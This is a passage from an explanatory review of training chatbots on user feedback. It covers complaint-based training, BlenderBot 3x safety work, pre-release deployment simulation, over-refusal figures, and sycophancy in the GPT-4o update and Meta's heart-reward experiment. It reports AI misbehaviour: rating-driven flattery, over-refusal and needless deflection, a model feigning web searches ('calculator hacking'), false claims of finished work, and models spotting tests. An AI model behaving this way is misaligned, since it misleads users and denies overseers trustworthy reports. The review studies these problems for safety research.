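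This could plausibly explain the 2025 result, but that study used a reward model as its judge, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested a general-purpose language model. The results for planted mistakes are also much more reliable than those for real complaints. When people checked the automatic decisions about which problems were fixed, agreement was 0.81 for planted mistakes but only 0.24 for real complaints, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For real conversations, "fixed" also means that the revision did what the user asked, so a user who wrongly insists that the earth is flat would count as having helped the model if it then agreed.

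The researchers had first discarded about half of the real feedback because it expressed personal taste or otherwise didn't apply to other users. They didn't train any models or test safety behaviour. Their study shows that a complaint can help repair the answer it refers to. This is necessary for learning from complaints, but it doesn't show that the learning will work.

### Training on complaints

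Wang and colleagues trained models on users' complaints without needing anyone to write better answers. They used WildFeedback, a dataset created by having GPT-4 label signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in WildChat conversations. About 12 percent of its 88,920 conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5 percent contained satisfaction, so complaints provided more training material than praise.

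The DRIFT method first trains the model on 491 conversations in which a user was dissatisfied with one answer and satisfied with a later one. It then treats each of the other answers that drew complaints as the worse answer in a pair. For the better answer, the current model writes a new one after seeing the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve. The developer repeats this with the updated model, so the new answers can improve as training goes on.

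The model learns from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. DPO gives a reply $y$ to a context $x$ the score

$$r = \beta \log \frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $p$ is the reply's probability under the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a fixed reference copy, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the comparison counts. Training raises the score of the better reply above that of the worse one. Like the CRINGE loss, it thus learns from a contrast, but between whole replies instead of single tokens.

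On WildBench, a test made from difficult user requests, DRIFT raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 48.7 to 51.7 and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 55.1 to 58.4. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 were 9 and 12 percentage points, but they fell to 3.0 and 1.8 points after correction for answer length. Much of that apparent improvement may come from longer answers.

A rival method that trained the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the satisfying answers lowered its WildBench score to 37.9 after two rounds. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so an answer that pleased a user in 2023 may be worse than what a newer model would write. Complaints go out of date less easily, because an answer that was unsatisfactory in 2023 is probably still poor.

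Both benchmarks measure general quality, not safety. DRIFT also carries a safety risk, because some users complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. The refusal is then labeled the worse answer in the training pair. If the new answer complies, the model learns to prefer compliance, even though the user was sincerely dissatisfied, not trolling. A safety classifier that checked both answers in each pair could catch some of these cases.

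### Self-distillation from a user's follow-up

DRIFT counts one complaint against a whole answer, even if most of it was fine. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use self-distillation to work out from the user's next message which words were at fault. Distillation normally trains one model to reproduce another's behaviour. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but it has extra information when it acts as the teacher.

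Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and asks for a one-word answer, yes or no. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user points out that she asked for one word. The conversation before the reply is $x$, the reply is $y$ and the complaint is $o$.

The method first records the probability that the model gave each token of its reply when it had seen only $x$. It then puts the complaint into the prompt, labelled as a future message from the user, and has the model calculate the probability of the same tokens again. The model doesn't write a new reply at this stage. It only reassesses the old one with the benefit of hindsight. The learning signal for token $y_i$ is

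$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the reply.

If the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.9, the signal is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. If it lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.30. (These probabilities are invented.) Training then makes "YES" somewhat more probable and the comma much less probable in the original conversation, where the complaint is absent. The next time someone asks for a yes or no, the model should stop after one word without needing a complaint first.

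The CRINGE loss would have penalised "YES" along with the rest of the reply. Self-distillation keeps the correct part, and it needs no ratings, reward model or rewritten answers. But if the model can't identify what a user is unhappy about, the two sets of probabilities will differ little or in the wrong places.

A user's follow-up should teach the model almost nothing if it is unrelated to the model's previous response. In one example, the model drafted an email and the user then asked for 27 times 4. The signal was close to zero for every word of the email. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative signals.

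Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which yielded about 50,000 replies with a user follow-up. The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Benchmark | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
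| Maths and coding (ArenaHard) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The larger model improved on every test, while the smaller one gained a lot on AlpacaEval 2 but got slightly worse at maths and coding. Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models gained less than 2 points on every test. When the researchers replaced WildFeedback with a random sample of WildChat, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen improved by only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and its maths and coding score fell slightly, by 0.6. Selecting conversations that contain feedback is therefore worthwhile.

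Imitating the logged answers did not produce the gains. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers cut the smaller model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9 and lowered its scores on all the other tests. A developer can therefore learn from users' messages in an old log even when the chatbot's answers are no longer worth copying.

None of these five benchmarks tests safety. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. If a user responds to a refusal with "stop lecturing me and answer", the hindsight probabilities will tend to count against the refusal. The model's existing safety training might counteract this, but the method adds no protection.

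The speed of learning makes this more serious. In a separate experiment, a model adapted to a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85 percent of the time. The model could also reverse what it had learned when the user's taste changed. Such a model could adapt quickly to someone who wants abuse, too. Keeping each user's changes separate would at least protect other users.

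One message can also contain several kinds of feedback. A user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy from cooking and then request an unrelated poem. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes SLIFT, a method that has the model split such a message into parts and sort them. A part is a "fix" if every valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, as with the factual correction. It is a "spec" if only some valid answers would satisfy it, as with the cooking analogy. The model does not learn from any other parts, such as the request for a poem.

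SLIFT then trains two small sets of added parameters. One learns the fixes through self-distillation and changes the model's default behaviour. The other checks each new answer and decides whether an optional refinement applies, so one user's taste for cooking analogies doesn't affect everyone's answers. This handles mixed feedback sensibly, but the sorting depends on what counts as a valid answer. If someone asks how to make a poison and complains about a refusal, a model that considers only the request could classify the complaint as a fix. The sorting can help with safety only if the definition of a valid answer includes it.

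### When learning on the job decays

BlenderBot 3x went through three rounds of training, but a chatbot that learned from its users every night would go through hundreds. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day, a model carried out tasks for simulated users, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. The study covered 127 runs, some a year long.

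Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy what a customer wanted. Before training, the smaller model scored about 13 out of 100. When it learned only from purchases that the shop's scoring marked as successful, it reached 62 within a week and stayed near that level. When it judged its own work without seeing the users' reactions, it averaged 55 after a week but 27 after two. In a longer experiment, the model judged its own attempts and could also see the users' reactions. Its score peaked at 52 around the sixth day and was 5 at the end of the year.

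Kongsilp then had a separate model do the judging, using only the user's request and reaction. Some simulated users were polite about failure, as real people often are. One version of the judge classified messages like "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as approval, so the shopping model learned from attempts in which it had bought nothing. Three of the shopping model's five runs fell to between 0 and 3 points after the first night and never recovered.

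The first night was decisive because the model had so few examples to learn from. Of 20 runs that used some version of this judge, seven trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 points or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never accepted an example to train on. Kongsilp also found a strong correlation between failed examples and poor final scores, but the first-night results are better evidence because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

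A stricter judge first decided whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0 percent of polite failures as successes, down from 15.8 percent, and four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But those four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though no more than a tenth of their examples were failures. The strict judge accepted about two examples a day, compared with about 20 for the shop's own scoring. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few examples caused the decline. A run that learned from two confirmed successes a day would help settle this.

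Users' reactions can mislead a model, even when read correctly, if users can't see whether they got what they needed. In a customer service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the database where the model was supposed to change their bookings and orders. They sincerely thanked it after many failures, and about 80 percent of the attempts it learned from had failed. The larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 percent in 30 days. Learning only from confirmed successes also lowered the rate, to 13 percent, perhaps because most of those successes involved airline bookings and the model lost skill at other tasks. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 percent could be due to chance.

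Medical and safety advice has the same problem. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that the rice is safe to eat, she may thank it and fall ill the next day, after the conversation has ended. A developer who trains the chatbot on her thanks will reinforce the bad advice, even if the software classifies her tone correctly.

Kongsilp's models were tiny by current standards, and in WebShop they mostly just learned to complete a purchase. The users were simulated, a company funded the work, and the tests measured task success, not safety. Larger models may judge themselves better and forget less. But the year-long runs that later collapsed to almost nothing had looked successful in the first week, so a gain after two or three rounds is weak evidence about continuous learning.

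## Training safe replies from hostile conversations

A chatbot can get better at conversation without getting safer. When Xu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot on good and bad replies, the share of its replies that their reward model scored as good rose from 83.3 to 90.4 percent. But in the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2 to 59.8 percent.

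To measure safety, the researchers had each version of the chatbot write new replies to conversations from the public demonstration, then ran their retrained safety classifier on the replies. They divided the conversations into four levels. At level 0, the original classifier had flagged no messages. At levels 1 and 2, it had flagged at least 1 percent of them, and the reward model had rated the chatbot's original replies as good at level 1 and bad at level 2. At level 3, the original classifier had flagged at least 5 percent of the messages, and the reward model had rated the original replies as bad. Level 3 therefore contains hostile conversations that had already gone badly, which are probably harder than typical hostile conversations.

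Training on good and bad replies changed the share of safe replies by less than half a percentage point at levels 0 to 2, and the share fell by 4.4 points at level 3. Xu and colleagues don't report how many replies they tested at each level, so the lack of any improvement is better supported than the drop at level 3, which could be due to chance.

They suggest that the reward model's scores reflected many things besides safety, and that some of the replies it labelled as good may have been unsafe. Crowdworkers had found only 1.1 percent of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, but 6.0 percent were nonsensical and 6.4 percent did not address what the user had just said. These labels could therefore mostly teach the chatbot to make sense and stay on topic. That helps in an ordinary conversation, but a sensible, on-topic reply can still be unsafe, for example if it agrees with a user who calls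 immigrants parasites.

### Teaching the chatbot what to say instead

Xu and colleagues wanted the model to write safe replies itself, so its safety classifier would rarely have to replace a draft. They tried several ways of adding safety examples to its training on good and bad replies.

| Training | Replies scored good (%) | Word overlap with experts' replies | Safe at level 0 (%) | Safe at level 3 (%) |
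|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3 | 16.52 | 98.2 | 64.2 |
| Good and bad replies | 90.4 | 17.48 | 97.8 | 59.8 |
| Plus penalties for unsafe replies | 71.3 | 12.27 | 98.0 | 64.8 |
| Plus one stock safe reply | 39.7 | 13.82 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Plus varied safe replies | 87.7 | 15.59 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Plus varied safe replies and penalties for needless deflection | 90.4 | 17.18 | 100 | 99.6 |
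| Plus all of these except the single stock reply | 88.8 | 17.35 | 100 | 99.8 |

**Penalising unsafe replies.** The researchers used the retrained classifier to find the chatbot's unsafe replies in the logs, then penalised those replies with the CRINGE loss. This barely improved safety and made the chatbot much worse at conversation. Xu and colleagues found that it too often produced incoherent messages, perhaps because the penalty taught it what not to say without giving it enough examples of what to say. If most of the model's likely replies to a hateful remark agree with the remark, penalising them all may leave the model producing nonsense.

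**One stock safe reply.** In 2020, the same team had tried replacing each unsafe reply with a stock message such as "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" They kept the conversation that had led to the reply and used ordinary fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate the message. Almost all the model's replies became safe, but the share scored as good fell to 39.7 percent because it used the stock message in harmless conversations too.

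Roughly 56 percent of the chatbot's replies were deflections, if we assume that the reward model rejected every deflection and approved 90.4 percent of the other replies, as it had before. The classifier would rate a chatbot that deflected every message as perfectly safe, so the safety score means little without a measure of quality.

Xu and colleagues explain that the same message appeared too often in the training data and had little connection to any particular conversation. A model can lower its training loss a good deal by making such a message more probable everywhere, without learning when to use it.

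The researchers next varied the safe replies by writing several templates with a gap for a topic, which they filled automatically with something the user had just mentioned. A user who insulted immigrants might be told that talking about immigrants seemed sensitive in this context. The share of good replies recovered to 87.7 percent, and safety stayed the same.

Word overlap with experts' replies recovered less, to 15.59, compared with 17.48 before the safety training. One possible reason is that the reward model gave high scores to deflections that mentioned the user's topic, even when an expert would have answered. Deflections that name the topic may also train the model to avoid topics instead of abuse, since the word "immigrants" can appear both in a question about applying for citizenship and in a message calling immigrants parasites.

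To reduce needless deflection, Xu and colleagues added examples of harmless conversations followed by a deflection, and used the CRINGE loss to make those deflections less probable. The training data now treated deflection as a good reply to an unsafe conversation and a bad reply to a safe one, so the model had to use the conversation to tell the two cases apart. The share of good replies returned to 90.4 percent, and 99.6 percent of replies at level 3 were safe.

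The CRINGE loss probably worked better here because the model had good alternatives to the replies it was trained to avoid. If it stops deflecting a question about noodles, its next most likely reply is probably about noodles, whereas a model that is trained not to agree with a bigot in one way may agree in another.

Restoring the penalties for unsafe replies raised safety at level 3 by another 0.2 points and overlap from 17.18 to 17.35, but the share of good replies fell by 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues call this a slight improvement, but with such mixed results it could as easily be no improvement.

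The near-perfect safety scores have a weakness because the same classifier chose the unsafe training examples and scored the replies. The model learned to avoid what this classifier flags, and any kind of unsafe reply that the classifier misses would count as safe in both training and testing. No humans judged the safety of the scored replies.

The classifier also mainly detects offensive content, so it would presumably pass every deflection. Changing the subject is a reasonable reply to an insult, but if a user says that he wants to kill himself, "Can we talk about something else?" could do serious harm. This training could make the chatbot worse in such a conversation without lowering its score.

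### Whether BlenderBot 3x became safer

Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that BlenderBot 3x "is shown to produce safer responses in challenging situations". Their evidence comes from the 3-billion-parameter model. They trained the 175-billion-parameter version on good and bad replies, as in their earlier experiments, but don't mention giving it the safe replies that had worked so well in the small model. But they labeled its training data with both the retrained safety classifier and the reward model, and discarded approved replies from conversations with users who had sent unsafe messages. The large model may therefore have learned more about safety from its feedback than the small one, but they didn't test it on the hostile conversations.

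Crowdworkers judged the large model's replies in 213 conversations that the researchers had selected because their contexts were safe. They rated 1.3 percent of the original model's replies inappropriate. The figure was still 1.3 percent after one round of training, then fell to 0.6 percent after two and 0.4 percent after three. The choice of safe contexts matters because training the small model on good and bad replies had hardly affected its safety either way at level 0, and any problem appeared only when the user was hostile.

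Xu and colleagues don't say how many replies the crowdworkers judged. If they judged 1,000, the number of inappropriate replies fell from about 13 to 4. If they judged 500, it fell from six or seven to two, which could well be due to chance.

The same test included versions of Meta's Llama that the researchers had fine-tuned on BlenderBot 3's original data. The 30-billion-parameter Llama gave good replies 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for the original BlenderBot 3, but only 0.6 percent of its replies were inappropriate. A chatbot can be much worse at conversation without being more offensive, so better overall quality is poor evidence that a chatbot has become safer.

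Members of the public also tried both large models and flagged 0.15 percent of the original model's replies as inappropriate, compared with 0.07 percent of BlenderBot 3x's. Both models used the retrained safety classifier, so the comparison isolates the effect of training the chatbot itself. But the test had only 957 conversations. If these were as long as the earlier ones and split evenly between the models, users flagged about nine replies from the original and four from BlenderBot 3x. Users also flagged more of BlenderBot 3x's replies as nonsensical and repetitive, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that all these numbers are small.

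The large model probably didn't become more offensive in ordinary conversation and may have become somewhat less so. For hostile conversations, the published results show only that the safe-reply method worked on a small model, as measured by the team's own classifier. The researchers could have tested the large model too, by having it continue the conversations from level 3 and paying crowdworkers to judge the results.

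### Testing new models on old conversations

The safety training that worked paired hostile conversations from the public with safe replies from templates that researchers wrote, so the users didn't have to be polite, honest or good at rating replies. Developers can similarly test a new model by having it write its own replies to old conversations.

OpenAI has long tested its models on real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. It calls these tests Challenging Prompts. They are useful for checking known weaknesses, but selecting prompts this way can distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on one prompt in 100, but on different prompts. The new model looks almost perfect on a test made from the old model's failures, even though it is no better in general use.

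In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that uses a representative sample instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, remove everything that came afterwards, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks each reply for misbehaviour such as disallowed sexual content or lying about using a tool. The researchers use the share of replies with each problem to forecast how common it will be after release, and later check the forecast against real traffic.

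They applied this to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, which may include many of the more sensitive conversations.

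According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a problem occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes in which a problem became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Challenging Prompts got seven right, about as many as guessing would.

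For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tested a simpler forecast, which assumed that every problem would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Their own method was no more accurate on average across all 20 problems. It did better on eight of the 11 that changed substantially, and those changes are what a developer most needs to know about. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, but they had updated the method after the model's release, so the forecasts were not made entirely in advance.

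The method's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to technical differences between the test system and the live one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

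Real prompts also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better because of it. The researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether its own conversations came from a test. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones, so it apparently couldn't tell the real and replayed conversations apart.

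A random sample is less useful for rare problems. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ replies is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a test of a million replies. The method also regenerates only a single reply, so it can't show what happens if a user keeps asking after a refusal. To find rare but catastrophic failures, developers still need people who deliberately try to provoke them.

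### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can replay conversations from WildChat instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They then compared the rate of each problem in these replies with OpenAI's figures from real use.

They call the predictions surprisingly accurate, but the margin that covers 95 percent of them is a factor of 11 above or below the real rate. A problem that affects one reply in 10,000 could look as common as one in 1,000 or as rare as one in 100,000. The method is better suited to comparing models. In a related test with three models, predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have less of a given problem 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

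WildChat's age and format limit what researchers can learn from it. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting. In 2023, few people could ask a chatbot to carry out tasks with tools, and predictions were far worse for problems that arise during those tasks, such as a model claiming to have finished work that it hasn't.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained a problem. For the 11 models that Anthropic researchers had also assessed with Petri, a tool that generates difficult test conversations, the two rankings were almost identical. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal a model's general tendency to misbehave or, as Sheahan and Carroll point out, that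 Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary mistakes. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may be lenient towards OpenAI models, though the ranking hardly changed when they used an older OpenAI model as the judge.

### Over-refusal

A useless chatbot can score well on a test that counts only harmful replies, as happened with BlenderBot's single stock reply. Sheahan and Carroll tracked 19 problems, but not over-refusal, which is declining a request that is fine to answer. For example, a chatbot might refuse to tell a user how much paracetamol is dangerous when their child has just swallowed some.

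Anthropic reports both kinds of mistake. It gives its models harmful requests and harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in seven languages and 16 areas such as illegal drugs and violent extremism. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, compares several models with and without a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Anthropic's own app adds a system prompt, while developers who connect to a model directly get it without one.

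| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, direct (%) | Harmless requests refused, direct (%) | Harmful requests handled safely, app (%) | Harmless requests refused, app (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46 | 0.35 | 98.79 | 0.55 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94 | 0.01 | 98.51 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65 | 0.59 | 99.20 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34 | 0.09 | 98.54 | 0.47 |

In the app, every model handled harmful requests safely more often but also refused harmless ones more often. For Opus 5, harmful answers fell by 2.2 percentage points and needless refusals rose by about 0.4 points. If a chatbot receives six harmless but sensitive requests for every harmful one, these instructions cause about one needless refusal for each harmful answer they prevent. They may still be worthwhile, because helping someone build a weapon is much worse than refusing to answer a question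 about history.

Developers can sometimes reduce either unsafe replies or needless refusals without increasing the other. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 handled slightly more harmful requests safely than Opus 5 and also refused fewer harmless ones. Penalties for needless deflection improved BlenderBot's conversation without making it less safe. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, however, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

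Over-refusal on these tests has been low for some time. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gave a rate of 0.08 percent for Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a later model, reports 0.23 percent. Small differences between reports mean little because Anthropic keeps changing the tests. In July 2026 it reported that Fable 5 handled 98.51 percent of harmful requests safely in the app, and in September it reported 99.54 percent for the same model, a difference well outside the stated margins of error.

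Anthropic's September report also shows that safety scores depend heavily on how strictly replies are graded. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 handled only 94.67 percent of harmful requests safely, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but explained in detail how to make injecting safer, an answer a doctor might well approve of. Anthropic acknowledges that its grading is deliberately strict, so a less cautious grader might count some of these failures as helpful replies.

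Refusal rates also don't measure the quality of refusals. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 more often explains what is wrong with a request, and may answer an extremist claim with relevant law or research. That is a better reply to a bigot than changing the subject, as BlenderBot does. But the explanations can reveal too much. When Opus 5 refused to help run a network of fake social media accounts, its explanation could help the user anticipate how platforms detect such accounts.

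Conversations about suicide are harder still, because refusing or changing the subject is not enough. In response to single messages about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 without a system prompt gave a harmless reply 99.3 percent of the time and refused only 0.09 percent of harmless requests. In longer conversations, with another model playing the user, Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout only 69 percent of the time. The app's instructions raised this to 90 percent.

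Real conversations can show whether a safety filter is blocking legitimate work. For its September report, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity conversations with earlier Claude models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many its filters would block. Fable 5.1's filters blocked far fewer than Fable 5's, but still more than Opus 5's. The true rate of needless blocking may be higher than the rate measured this way, because people may have stopped asking Claude for help with legitimate work after an earlier filter blocked it.

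## When sincere users reward harmful answers

A troll filter isn't designed to exclude a user who sincerely likes hearing that her business plan is brilliant or that her sister is to blame for their quarrel. Her thumbs up accurately records what she liked. If a developer trains a chatbot on ratings like hers, it learns to flatter people.

### Approval and benefit

A rating records how satisfied a user is when she gives it, so it can't account for harm that comes later, as with the bad advice about the rice. She may also never notice the harm, or someone else may suffer it.

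In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people solved problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. Most participants couldn't tell them apart, and they gave both equally high ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. Training a chatbot on equal ratings would neither encourage nor discourage sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found ratings that would teach a chatbot to be sycophantic. People who received sycophantic replies about a conflict rated them 0.38 points higher for quality on the study's scale and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. They also felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 1.08 points, and were less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.53 points. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who doesn't rate the reply.

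Ratings from a commercial chatbot show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a language model to find three kinds of conversation: those that could leave people with false beliefs, those in which people handed moral judgements to Claude, and those in which people handed it personal decisions. All three kinds got a thumbs up more often than the average conversation.

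They then looked for signs that the harm had happened. Approval was still above average among users who had adopted a false belief. It was well below average among users who had acted on Claude's judgement or sent messages it had written, because many of them expressed regret. Some had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives, then returned to write things like "it wasn't me". Ratings can therefore reflect harm, but only if users notice it before they rate the answer.

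This comparison can't show that users preferred the harmful answers, because they didn't see alternatives. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so differences in subject probably don't explain it, though someone who asks for help with a love letter may be in a better mood than someone whose code won't run. Serious cases were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations. The most common of the three severe problems, a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

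Users who approve of a supportive answer are sometimes right. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' posts about ChatGPT's sycophancy. One user wrote "I can't tell what's real anymore", while others said that validation had helped them or that it was a legitimate technique in therapy. A developer who discounted all praise for supportive answers would lose some accurate feedback.

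### How training amplifies a small preference

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect once a model trains on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with her 20 percent of the time before training. Raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 60 percent of the time. A reward model that learns from their comparisons will give the agreeing reply a higher score, $r_1$, than the correction's score, $r_0$. By the usual formula for comparing two replies, the gap is

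$$r_1 - r_0 = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

Developers usually train the model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour. If $p$ is the probability of agreeing before training and $p'$ the probability afterwards, the best solution to this problem satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{c(r_1-r_0)},$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the developer favours reward over staying close to the original model. With $c = 1$, the model agrees with the false belief 27 percent of the time. With $c = 5$ it agrees 65 percent of the time, and with $c = 10$ more than 90 percent, although the raters' preference never changed.

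This example assumes that all agreeing replies get one score and all corrections another. If scores vary within each group, strong training can increase sycophancy because a few agreeing replies score extremely high, even if corrections score better on average. The formula also shows that if a model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has little sycophancy to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her. The agreeing replies averaged a higher score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Keeping the highest-scoring of several replies from a model made its answers more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the others.

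They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message rates the answer. If she believes that vaccines cause autism, she may both ask a question that assumes it and prefer the answer that confirms it. A rater chosen independently is less likely to share her mistake. The conjecture is important for public feedback because users always rate replies to their own messages, but the researchers didn't test it. A developer could test it by having independent raters compare the same pairs of replies that users compared.

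### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update reached everyone the next day. The new version flattered people, but it also tried to please them by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", as OpenAI later put it.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations.

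Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

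OpenAI therefore blamed the ratings only in part. Neither account describes a version of the update trained without the new signal, which would have shown how much difference the ratings made. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was, because the first account describes them as a normal part of how OpenAI trains its models.

OpenAI's pre-release test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A/B tests count thumbs up and thumbs down, among other things. A model trained to earn more thumbs up would probably do well on such a test whether or not its answers were better, so the result was weak evidence that training on the ratings had been a good idea.

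Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified delaying the release even though its measurements were good. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

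OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and explain known limitations when it announced updates. In its first account, it also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that soon turns out badly, but it would do less for people who remain content with a false belief, such as the Claude users who adopted one and still approved of the conversation.

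### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

OpenAI gave no figures for how much the ratings changed GPT-4o. Meta has published a more informative experiment with its Meta AI chatbot, whose users can put a heart on a reply they love. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get hearts. They then used this model and two others, which scored helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

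The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much hearts counted towards the reward. Each version then answered at least a million messages from real users. The safety and helpfulness results come from separate tests.

| | Hearts not counted | Low weight on hearts | High weight on hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
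| Unsafe answers | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
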